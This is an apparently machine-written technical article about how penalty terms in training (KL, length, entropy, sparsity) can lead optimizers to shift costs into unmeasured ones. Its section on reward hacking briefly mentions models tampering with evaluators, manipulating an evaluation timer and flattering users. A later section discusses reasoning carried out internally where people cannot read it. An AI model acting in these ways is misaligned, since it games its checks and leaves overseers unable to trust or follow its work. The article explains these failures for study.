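# How optimizers shift costs from penalized terms into unpenalized ones

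## How penalty terms work in training

An optimizer trains a machine-learning model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, to make a formula called the objective as high as possible. Many objectives combine a task term, which scores how well the model does its job, with a penalty term, which subtracts something for a quantity the designer wants kept low, such as the length of an answer or the distance between the model and an earlier version of itself. Designers use such penalties throughout the training of language models, and also in the tools they build to look inside those models. An optimizer can sometimes lower the penalty without serving the purpose the designer added it for.

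### The general objective

In symbols, the optimizer looks for parameters $\theta$ that maximize

$$J(\theta) = T(\theta) - \lambda\, C(\theta)$$

where $T$ is the task term, $C$ is the penalty term and $\lambda \geq 0$ is the coefficient, which sets how heavily the penalty weighs against the task. Depending on the literature the coefficient may also appear as $\alpha$ or $\beta$. A bonus is a penalty with its sign reversed.

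The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much task score a one-unit reduction in the penalty is worth. Suppose version A of a model scores 0.80 on the task with a penalty value of 10, and version B scores 0.74 with a penalty value of 4. At $\lambda = 0.005$, the objective is 0.75 for A and 0.72 for B, so training favors A. At $\lambda = 0.02$, it is 0.60 for A and 0.66 for B, so training favors B. B's task score is 0.06 lower and its penalty is 6 units lower, so B scores higher on the objective whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.01.

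Raising the coefficient acts much like tightening a limit on the penalty value. Suppose B, which has a penalty value of 4, is the best model overall at $\lambda = 0.02$. No model with a penalty value of 4 or less can do better on the task, because it would have a higher task term and no larger deduction, and so would beat B overall. B is therefore also the best model at the task among those with a penalty value of 4 or less.

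A larger coefficient can only lower that implied limit or leave it where it was. Let $(T_1, C_1)$ be the best result at $\lambda_1$ and $(T_2, C_2)$ the best at a larger $\lambda_2$. Each is at least as good as the other at its own coefficient:

$$T_1 - \lambda_1 C_1 \geq T_2 - \lambda_1 C_2, \qquad T_2 - \lambda_2 C_2 \geq T_1 - \lambda_2 C_1$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)(C_1 - C_2) \geq 0$, and hence $C_2 \leq C_1$.

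Going from a desired limit to a coefficient is harder than the reverse. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) set out the standard result in *Position*. If the problem is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and meets some regularity conditions, every attainable limit has a matching coefficient, known as its Lagrange multiplier. Training a neural network is rarely a convex problem. One of the paper's examples amounts to minimizing $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ under a limit, for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$. A limit of 0.5 has a good solution, with a loss of about 0.87, but no coefficient reaches it. Raising the coefficient still tightens the limit, but in one jump, because the best penalized solution has $\sin x = 1$ for any coefficient below 1 and $\sin x = 0$ for any coefficient above 1. Ramirez and colleagues conclude that designers who have a definite limit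 in mind should impose it directly.

### Language models as policies

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A sampling program draws one, appends it and repeats until it draws a marker that ends the response. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of these steps:

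$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) defines a policy as a mapping from the state a system is in to the action it takes. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far and the action is the next token, so "the policy" means the language model in training.

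In each round of training, the algorithm samples some responses, scores them, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make high-scoring responses more probable. The two main varieties of this training differ in where the score comes from.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) it comes, indirectly, from people. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed labelers four candidate continuations of a text and asked for the best one. They then trained a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number $r(x,y)$. Its training pushed up the probability of the labeler's choice $b$, with that probability defined as

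$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

The policy, a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2, was then trained against the reward model. For tasks such as continuing a passage in a positive tone, 5,000 human choices were enough to build a reward model that scored two million sampled responses.

Training on mathematics and programming can use a simpler reward, because a program can check the answer. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *ReSyn* (2026) describes a verifier that returns 1 for a solution it classifies as correct and 0 otherwise. A common way to use these rewards is to sample a group of answers to the same question and subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If one answer in four is correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The optimizer then makes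 the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

Penalties are usually subtracted from the reward. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) derive the update for the KL penalty in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* and find that each response pushes on the parameters in proportion to its reward minus its share of the penalty. A response with a reward of 1.0 and a deduction of 0.2 pushes as hard as one with a reward of 0.8 and no deduction.

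### KL divergence: staying close to a reference model

The reference model is a fixed earlier model, usually the one from which training started. KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence, in full) is the average, over what the policy produces, of the log ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, \log\bigl(\pi(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

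If the reference model answers a question "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5 each, and the policy has moved to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 \approx 0.37$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows large when the policy puts a lot of probability on responses to which the reference model assigns very little.

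In practice nobody sums over all possible responses. The training program samples a response from the policy, computes its probability under both models, and subtracts the log ratio from the reward. Ziegler and colleagues used

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Averaged over samples, the deduction comes to $\beta$ times the KL divergence.

Ziegler and colleagues used a KL penalty partly because a reward model learns from a limited range of text, and its scores mean little far outside that range. The penalty keeps the policy where the scores are still valid. In the style tasks, labelers judged only the style, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. In *Regularization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert writes that the penalty is meant to stop models from repeating themselves, switching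 languages or producing nonsense when they train too hard against a reward. The penalty checks for sensible output only indirectly, by comparing the policy's probabilities with those of a model that already writes sensibly.

The same 2019 paper also shows the link between coefficients and limits. Runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, the researchers therefore set a target divergence and adjusted $\beta$ by at most 2% per step, raising it when the measured divergence was above the target and lowering it when below. With a target of 8 nats and a measured value of 12, $\beta$ goes up by the full 2%.

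Whether training includes a KL penalty now depends on the kind of reward. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 still use one, but training with verifiable rewards has moved away from it. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert lists recent recipes without the penalty, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, and notes that a verifier is much less prone to over-optimization than a learned reward model. In one recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, and the developers set its coefficient to zero.

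### Length: saving computation and time

The penalty here measures $|y|$, the number of tokens in the response. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) sets out the simplest version, in which a correct answer gets a reward of $1 - \gamma |y|$ and a wrong answer gets 0. With $\gamma = 0.0001$, a correct answer gets 0.95 if it is 500 tokens long and 0.80 if it is 2,000.

Length matters most for reasoning models, which write intermediate text, also called chain of thought, before the final answer. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that without a length term, a correct answer earns the same reward at 50 tokens as at 2,000. Yet every token takes computation to produce, and the user has to wait for it and perhaps read it. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) aim to reduce the expense of running the model, the delay for the user and the carbon emissions.

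Their formula compares each response with the other correct responses to the same prompt. A correct answer earns

$$1 - \alpha\, \sigma\!\left(\frac{|y| - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth curve rising from 0 to 1. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a correct answer of average length earns 0.90, and one that is a standard deviation longer earns about 0.85. Because the comparison is within a prompt, hard problems that need long solutions do not suffer for it, and because $\alpha$ stays below 1, a long correct answer always beats a wrong one. On a model with 7 billion parameters, Arora and Zanette cut tokens by about half on grade-school problems with similar accuracy, and by 16% on problems from a national mathematics competition with slightly higher accuracy. Raising $\alpha$ gave shorter answers still.

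Other developers have written the penalty differently. *MiniCPM-o 4.5* (2026), a report on a released model that handles speech and video, describes a term that runs from +0.5 for the shortest response in a group to −0.5 for the longest. The term shrinks when the lengths are close together and never rewards a wrong answer for being short. The developers left it out for the first 480 training steps. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) tests a penalty that is zero up to 12,000 tokens and then falls in a straight line to −1 at 14,000, so a correct answer of 13,000 tokens loses 0.5. An answer that takes 3,000 tokens but could have taken 300 loses nothing under this last formula, but loses some reward under the others. Although these length penalties all serve roughly the same purpose, an optimizer responds to the exact function used.

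### Entropy: keeping alternatives open

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For the next token it is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

with the sum running over the vocabulary. Four equally likely tokens give $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats, while one token at 0.97 and three at 0.01 give about 0.17. A policy that always produces the same token has entropy zero.

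Designers usually want more entropy during training, so they add it to the objective as a bonus. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual form for language models as the task term plus $\beta$ times the average of the entropy $H_t$ over the tokens of a response.

An entropy bonus is meant to encourage exploration. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy tries. If an early, mediocre strategy earns some reward, the policy tries it more often, and better strategies may never come up. Mnih and colleagues, training agents on video games and simulated robots, found that an entropy bonus improved exploration by discouraging the policy from settling too soon on a poor deterministic strategy. They credit the technique to a 1991 paper by Williams and Peng. Language models trained on groups of answers also need variety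 because, if every answer in a group is the same, every reward equals the average and the rewards provide no learning signal. However, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) calls the bonus's role in language-model training "less clear" than in classical reinforcement learning.

Exploring means trying alternatives that differ in ways that could matter to the task. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over tokens, so four equally likely tokens give 1.39 nats whether they begin four different proofs or are four ways to write "therefore".

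Entropy is also part of the KL penalty. Splitting the log ratio gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -H(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

with $H(\pi)$ now the entropy over whole responses. Lowering the divergence thus favors a policy that is spread out and whose outputs the reference model finds probable. This is why Ziegler and colleagues could list "entropy bonus" among the roles of their KL term.

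### L0 and L1: using few features

The last penalty belongs to a tool for studying models. When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, often thousands of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites this list as a sum of a few learned directions. Each of its units, or latents, has an activation $f_i$, which says how strongly the unit is present, and a decoder direction $d_i$, which is what the unit contributes to the sum. For an activation vector $h$, the autoencoder computes the $f_i$ from $h$ and reconstructs

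$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a fixed offset. The task term is reconstruction accuracy, $-\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$. There are typically many more latents than numbers in $h$, so accurate reconstruction alone would be easy and would tell a researcher little.

The penalty is meant to keep the number of active latents small. L0 is the number of nonzero activations and L1 is the sum of their absolute values, so activations of 0, 3, 0 and 0.5 have an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 3.5. L0 matches the goal more closely, but it is hard to train on because a small change in the parameters usually leaves the count unchanged, which gives the optimizer no gradient to follow. L1 became a common substitute because it changes smoothly as activations shrink. Some designs instead limit the number of active latents directly by keeping only the $k$ largest activations and setting the rest to zero.

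Researchers want the latents to be interpretable. If ten latents account for an activation vector, and each stands for one recognizable thing, such as text in French or the name of a city, then a person can tell what the model is representing at that point. L0 measures only how many latents are active. To find out whether each latent stands for one recognizable thing, researchers have to use other methods, such as reading the passages on which it is active.

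## What counts as shifting a cost

A designer who adds a penalty wants to reduce one cost but usually penalizes another that is easier to compute. For example, a designer might penalize tokens to reduce the total cost of getting a usable answer. That total is the intended cost, and the token count is the measured cost. The unmeasured remainder is the part of the intended cost that the token count leaves out, such as the follow-up question a user has to ask when the first answer was too short.

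### The definition

Write $K$ for the intended cost, $C$ for the measured cost and $U$ for the unmeasured remainder, all in the same units, so that

$$K = C + U$$

Now compare a model before and after some change, with $\Delta$ for the difference (after minus before). The change is a cost shift if it meets three conditions:

1. The measured cost falls: $\Delta C < 0$.
2. The model roughly keeps its task performance, in the sense that any loss in the task term is smaller than the saving in the penalty: $-\Delta T < \lambda\,|\Delta C|$.
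3. The intended cost does not fall: $\Delta K \geq 0$.

Conditions 1 and 2 together mean that the objective goes up, so training favors the change. Conditions 1 and 3 together mean that $\Delta U \geq |\Delta C|$, so the remainder grew by at least as much as the measured cost fell. Anyone who claims that a cost shifted therefore has to name what grew, and it has to be separately measurable, like seconds of running time. If a faulty program counts only every other token, the measured cost halves but the remainder doesn't grow, so no cost has shifted.

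Partial shifts are common. If an answer gets 100 tokens shorter but its unpenalized costs grow by the equivalent of 60 tokens, the total cost falls by only 40, and the penalty overstates the reduction. Often the penalized and unpenalized costs have no common unit, as with nats and incoherent sentences, so the designer has to measure the intended cost directly before and after optimization. For a bonus the signs reverse, so an entropy bonus produces a cost shift when entropy rises but exploration does not.

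### Free shifts, substitutions and concentrations

A free shift doesn't change the model's function. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has an L1 penalty on its activations, and one latent with activation 4 and direction $d$ contributes $4d$ to the output. If the activation drops to 2 and the direction grows to $2d$, the contribution is still $4d$, but the latent's penalty is halved.

A substitution changes the model's behavior and may lower its task score, but by less than the penalty it saves. Suppose a model is penalized 0.0005 per token and cuts an answer from 400 tokens to 250. This lowers its penalty by 0.075 and its task score from 0.90 to 0.88. The user then needs a 200-token follow-up exchange, which brings the total to 450 tokens.

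In a concentration, the optimizer makes a large change in a few places, where it has little effect on an averaged penalty. Suppose a policy that differed from the reference model by 0.02 nats at each of 1,000 tokens now differs by 5 nats at two tokens and not at all elsewhere. The average has halved to 0.01, but at those two tokens the policy almost always picks a word that the reference model gave a probability below 1%. If the designer wanted to prevent extreme departures from the reference model, the cost they meant to penalize has gone up.

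### Honest savings, accepted trade-offs and bias

Shortening a model's reasoning removes a cost rather than shifting it when the missing tokens were unnecessary. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports that models trained on mathematics with a length penalty did less redundant self-checking and stopped sooner once they had the answer. Their responses also got shorter on science questions, programming and other tasks outside the training set, with very little loss of accuracy.

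Token count alone does not show whether a model has made a real saving or shifted a cost. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) points out that a short trace from its query-prediction model may mean that the user's intent was obvious, or that the model guessed a popular query without using the input. A length penalty can also stop producing real savings partway through training. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) finds that early in training, shorter responses were more often correct, so the length penalty and the task term both favored them. The correlation then weakened, and the policy moved from cutting redundant reasoning toward thinking too little. With larger penalty coefficients, accuracy fell more for the same reduction in length.

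In an accepted trade-off, the intended cost really falls, and the designer gives up task performance in return, at the rate the coefficient sets. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) gives an example in which a model with a billion parameters earned 1 for a correct answer minus 0.005 per token. After 50 training steps, its mean response on grade-school mathematics had dropped from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy from 53.9% to 35.6%. The 49 tokens saved were worth 0.245 and the lost accuracy only 0.183, so the objective rose. The result is poor because the designer set the coefficient too high, but the model did use fewer tokens, and the task term records the loss of accuracy.

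A penalty can also bias a model without shifting a cost into an unpenalized term. An L2 penalty grows with the squares of a model's coefficients. *Sparse-QITE* (2026), a paper on quantum simulation, notes that this makes the solution more stable and shrinks the coefficients continuously, typically without setting any to zero. If the data alone would put a coefficient at 3, minimizing $(a-3)^2 + 0.5\,a^2$ puts it at 2. The designer gets the stable estimate they wanted, but it is too small. *Adaptive Norm-Based Regularization for Neural Networks* (2026) similarly warns that penalizing the constant offsets in each layer of a neural network can make the model underfit its data. In these cases, only the error of the fit grows, and the task term already measures that error.

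### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They compare the true reward with a proxy, the stand-in that the optimizer actually works on. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

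where $J$ is the total reward a policy can expect. In their example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the proxy pays only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone beats cleaning the other two rooms by 1 to 0, although its true value is 1 against 2. If the proxy pays for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible.

This notion is very broad. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set of policies includes every stochastic policy, a pair of rewards falls outside it only if one of them is constant or the two rank all policies identically. Later usage is also broad. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking by a correlation between proxy and true reward that breaks down under optimization. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, treat wordiness, flattery, unfaithful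 reasoning and tampering with the evaluator as ways to exploit the same gap between the two rewards. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) even includes under-investment in unmeasured aspects of quality, which would cover most substitutions.

To distinguish reward hacking from cost shifting, it helps to keep "reward hacking" for exploits of the task term, where the score rises without the model doing the job better. *EvalSafetyGap* gives the example of a model that manipulates the timer in its own evaluation. If the task term scored exactly how well the model does the job, reward hacking would disappear, but cost shifts would remain because they exploit the penalty. With the original task term and $\lambda$ set to zero, cost shifts would disappear because there would be no penalty left to lower. Reward hacking would remain, and might get worse if the penalty was a KL term that had limited it.

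Goodhart's law, in its popular form, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, and most of them work without anything moving:

- **Regressional:** the measure is the goal plus noise, so selecting high scores also selects lucky noise. If both are normally distributed and the goal has three times the variance of the noise, a case that scores 10 above average is only 7.5 above average on the goal, in expectation.
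- **Extremal:** optimization reaches conditions in which the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds.
- **Causal:** intervening on the measure breaks its link to the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may go with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better.
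- **Adversarial:** another agent, with goals of its own, works on the measure.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) grades the outcomes by what happens to the goal as selection on the measure gets stricter. In the "benign" case, the correlation between the two fades to zero but the goal still rises to its maximum. In the "weak" case, the goal never exceeds some level below its maximum, and in the "strong" case it falls to its minimum. These grades describe how badly the measure and the goal diverge. A cost shift is one way they can diverge, and to establish one, an investigator also has to find where the cost went.

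### Hard cases

Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs written as code. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski et al., 2025) trained a model to shorten such proofs and applied it repeatedly, keeping the shortest valid version each time. On 194 proofs of competition problems, the average length fell from 334 tokens to 75. Of these proofs, 114 became more than 10% faster to check, but a few became far slower, including one that went from 4.9 seconds to 74.6. The model had shortened that proof by removing a command that eliminated 69 of 71 cases before a brute-force search.

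Whether that proof is a saving depends on why someone wanted it shorter. Gu and colleagues want shorter proofs because long ones are hard for people to understand, less suitable as training data and slow to check. For someone who cares about checking time, the 74.6-second proof shifts the cost from text to computation, but it may well be a saving for someone assembling training data.

A terse proof can leave a human reader to reconstruct the steps it skips, but it doesn't have to. Macbeth (2025), in slides on AI-generated proofs, describes a style with few steps, each a call to a standard algorithm that may take a lot of computation, as "hard to write but easy to read". Macbeth's solution to one olympiad problem starts with an expression that is clearly nonnegative, then expands and halves it. The computer does the algebra, so the reader has little to follow.

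It is harder to say whether a model has shifted a cost when it stops writing out its steps because it has learned to do them internally. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) deliberately trained models to carry out intermediate steps in their activations instead of in writing. The models could then solve problems that had previously required written steps, about as fast as if they were answering without any. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) reaches a similar result by gradually deleting the written steps during training until none are left.

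If the length penalty was meant to save computation, the shorter output is a real saving. A standard language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token, so fitting more of the problem into that arithmetic adds no computation. But if the designer wanted the model to reason less, or wanted its reasoning to be easier for people to follow, the cost has shifted, because the model still carries out the steps but nobody can read them.

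Researchers can estimate how much reasoning a model could hide like this. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* adapts a measure by Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026), the length of the longest chain of computation in a model that does not pass through something readable, such as written tokens. It approximates how much unwritten step-by-step reasoning a model could do, which may be more than it does. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* instead tests behavior, measuring how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete without writing anything down. That length has been doubling about half as fast as the comparable length for software tasks with written reasoning. Redwood Research attributes most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning, so there is probably still a limit on how much of a long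 argument a model can work through internally.

In other cases, the available numbers only partly show whether a cost was shifted. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model to answer directly, without reasoning at length in the answer, by penalizing words such as "wait" and "hmm" that tend to mark such reasoning. In mathematics answers sampled near the end of training, the average count of these words was 0.6 with the penalty and 7.3 in a run without it. The model might have dropped the reasoning, or only the words. The rates per 1,000 characters were 0.21 and 0.75, which implies answers of very roughly 2,900 characters with the penalty and 9,700 without. Since the answers were so much shorter, at least some of the reasoning seems to have been dropped. The remaining text could still contain reasoning without the usual markers, and someone would have to read it to find out.

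Sometimes nobody has said what a penalty is for. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward design to contracts, which people leave incomplete because they cannot foresee everything or because spelling it all out is impractical. They expect to renegotiate later or to have an adjudicator fill the gaps. Similarly, someone has to state which cost the penalty was meant to capture, and should do so before looking at the results. Otherwise they can easily pick a purpose that makes almost any change look like a saving or a shift.

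Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy in a simulator of diabetes treatment with a reward that penalized the price of insulin. The policy gave slightly less insulin, and patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. Whether this counts as shifting a cost depends on the reward's stated purpose, because the behavior is the same either way. If the purpose was to spend less on insulin, the policy achieved it, and the fault is that the task term gave too little weight to health. If the purpose was to lower the total cost of caring for the patient, the policy shifted the cost to the treatment those glucose levels would later require.

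### Is this only bad specification?

A skeptic could accept all of this and still argue that a cost shift is just an incomplete objective, because a designer who cared about the remainder should have included it. Researchers have studied incomplete objectives for years. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world of limited resources in which the objective includes only some of the things a person values, and gives conditions under which optimizing it indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a classification by Pan and colleagues (2022) that divides reward errors into misweighting, ontological and scope errors. Most cost shifts would fit one of these categories.

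Every cost shift is a specification error, as the skeptic says, but "the specification was bad" fits any disappointing result. The claim that a cost has shifted is testable because it predicts that a particular, named quantity rises as the penalized term falls. A designer can check this by training at several penalty coefficients. If no such quantity rises, as in an ordinary trade-off, the diagnosis is wrong and a smaller coefficient may be enough.

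The narrower notion also helps predict when adjusting the coefficient will fail. The substitution described earlier, which lost 0.02 of task score to save 150 tokens, improves the overall objective only when the coefficient is above about 0.00013 per token, so a low enough coefficient prevents it. A free shift loses no task score, so it improves the objective at any coefficient above zero. *Many Wrongs Make a Right* (2026), a paper on statistical inference, gives an example in which the penalty disappears entirely. Its model mixes two distributions, $p = \kappa s + (1-\kappa)b$, and $s$, $b$ and $\kappa$ can be rescaled together without changing $p$. Such a rescaling affects only one term, a penalty on the relative scale of $s$ and $b$, so the optimizer brings that penalty to exactly zero at any positive coefficient. This was the intended result, because the penalty was there to fix the scale.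 A penalty meant to hold down a real cost could vanish in the same way without reducing that cost.

Identifying what the penalty leaves out suggests a specific fix, which is to penalize it. Gu and colleagues did this for their proofs by penalizing Lean's own count of computing work instead of length. None of the 194 proofs was slower than the original, and the number that became more than 10% faster rose from 114 to 138. The proofs were longer, averaging 96 tokens instead of 75.

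## Why optimization moves cost to what is not measured

A penalty discourages one kind of cost and leaves the incentives on the others unchanged. The argument that optimization will then shift cost to what is not measured rests on four premises. First, the penalty omits part of the intended cost. Second, the model can do the same job with less of the measured cost and more of the unmeasured one. Third, this swap worsens the task term by less than it reduces the penalty. Fourth, training finds the swap. Economists worked out much of this argument for employees decades before anyone applied it to language models.

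### Paying for one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs in which an employer can measure only some of what matters. One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Opponents of such plans argued that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

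In the model, a teacher puts effort $e_1$ into basic skills and $e_2$ into higher-order thinking, at a personal cost $c(e_1, e_2)$. The school pays a fixed wage plus $\alpha$ per unit of measured performance in basic skills. It has no measure of thinking skills, so it pays nothing extra for them. The teacher adds effort to each task until one more unit costs as much as it pays:

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial e_1} = \alpha, \qquad \frac{\partial c}{\partial e_2} = 0$$

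The second condition can hold at a positive $e_2$ because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers like some of their work and would do it without a bonus. If the school raises $\alpha$, then $e_1$ goes up, and $e_2$ has to adjust to keep the second condition true. Differentiating that condition gives

$$\frac{de_2}{de_1} = -\frac{c_{12}}{c_{22}}$$

Here $c_{22}$, which is positive, is the rate at which effort on thinking skills gets harder as the teacher does more of it, and $c_{12}$ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. If $c_{12}$ is positive, the tasks are substitutes, and a bigger bonus for basic skills reduces effort on thinking skills. If $c_{12}$ is negative, they are complements, and a bigger bonus raises effort on both.

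To put numbers on this, take

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}e_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}e_2^2 + k\,e_1 e_2 - 6e_1 - 6e_2$$

where the last two terms are the teacher's enjoyment of the work. With $k = 0.5$ the tasks are substitutes. A teacher with no bonus puts 4 units into each, and a bonus of 3 changes this to 8 and 2. With $k = -0.5$ they are complements, and the same bonus raises the two efforts from 12 each to 16 and 14.

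The best bonus rate therefore depends on the task the bonus doesn't pay for. If the test measures basic skills perfectly, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best rate reduces to $\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,c_{12}/c_{22}$, where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are what the school gains from one more unit of effort on each task. If both are worth 3, the best rate is 1.5 in the substitutes case above and 4.5 in the complements case. If thinking skills are worth twice as much as basic skills, the best rate with substitutes is zero, even though the test measures basic skills without error.

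They also prove that the best contract can be one with no bonus at all. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not how carefully they work, and careless work is worth nothing. The contractor doesn't mind how they divide their attention between punctuality and care. On a fixed wage they will divide it as the homeowner asks, but any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads them to put all their attention into finishing on time.

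A penalty works like a bonus for reducing the measured cost. Reducing that cost can raise another, usually because the answer still has to be right. Work that the model stops doing in one place may then have to happen in another. Fatigue and enjoyment can't explain the tradeoff, because a language model does not get tired or enjoy its work.

### When the objective leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell replace the employee with a machine that keeps optimizing whatever objective a person gives it. The state of the world has $L$ attributes, each with a lowest possible value, and the person's utility strictly increases in every one of them. A single constraint limits all the attributes together, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The machine's objective, or proxy, increases in only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$. The machine raises this proxy as high as the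 constraint allows.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles at some state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its lowest value, the machine could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum.

In one illustration, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. A person's utility is the sum of the four, none can go below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best mix is 5 of each, for a utility of 20. If the system optimizes a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement quality, it ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two. Compared with the best mix, the proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while the person's utility falls from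 20 to 14.1.

A second theorem gives a condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For any level of utility $u$, the set of feasible states at least that good must be compact, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than $u$. Some state in this set has the highest proxy value. From there, the machine can still raise a proxy attribute by lowering an omitted one, as long as the omitted one can fall further. The resulting state has a higher proxy value than anything in the set, so it must lie outside the set, and a machine that keeps raising its proxy eventually produces a state worse than $u$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the compactness condition is necessary as well as sufficient, and that diminishing returns, with a few other assumptions, are enough to satisfy it. They also propose remedies, such as holding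 the omitted attributes constant or letting a person revise the proxy as the machine optimizes.

The proxy in these theorems gives the omitted attributes no weight. A penalized training objective usually gives them some weight indirectly, because the task term gets somewhat worse when unmeasured costs grow. How much worse it gets determines the penalty coefficient at which the optimizer starts to shift costs.

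### A threshold in the coefficient

Suppose a task needs 10 units of work. The model can do $x$ units itself, or leave $u$ units to the user, whose work counts for only half as much, so that

$$x + \frac{u}{2} = 10$$

The penalty charges $\lambda$ for each unit of $x$. Nobody measures $u$ directly, but the task term drops by 0.1 for each unit of it, because graders slightly prefer complete answers. If the model can earn $T_0$ by doing everything itself, the objective is

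$$J = T_0 - 0.1u - \lambda x = T_0 - 10\lambda + \left(\frac{\lambda}{2} - 0.1\right)u$$

When $\lambda$ is below 0.2, the bracket is negative and the best choice is $u = 0$ and $x = 10$. When $\lambda$ is above 0.2, the bracket is positive and the best choice is the largest possible $u$, which gives $u = 20$ and $x = 0$. The measured cost then falls from 10 to 0, while the total cost, $x + u$, doubles from 10 to 20. The threshold is 0.2 because replacing one unit of the model's work takes two units of the user's work, each of which lowers task value by 0.1.

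A low coefficient can do some good in the same setting. If the model starts out doing 14 units of work and 4 of them are unnecessary, any positive coefficient makes it worth dropping those 4.

| Coefficient | Measured cost $x$ | Unmeasured cost $u$ | Total cost | Task value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before the penalty) | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.19 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
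| 0.21 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 2 |

A designer who looks only at $x$ would think the penalty works well at a coefficient of 0.10 and even better at 0.21. The drop in task value is visible, but at 0.21 the penalty falls by 2.1 and the task term falls by only 2, so the objective still improves. A trial at a low coefficient would not have revealed the problem, because the measured cost and the total cost fell together until no waste was left to remove.

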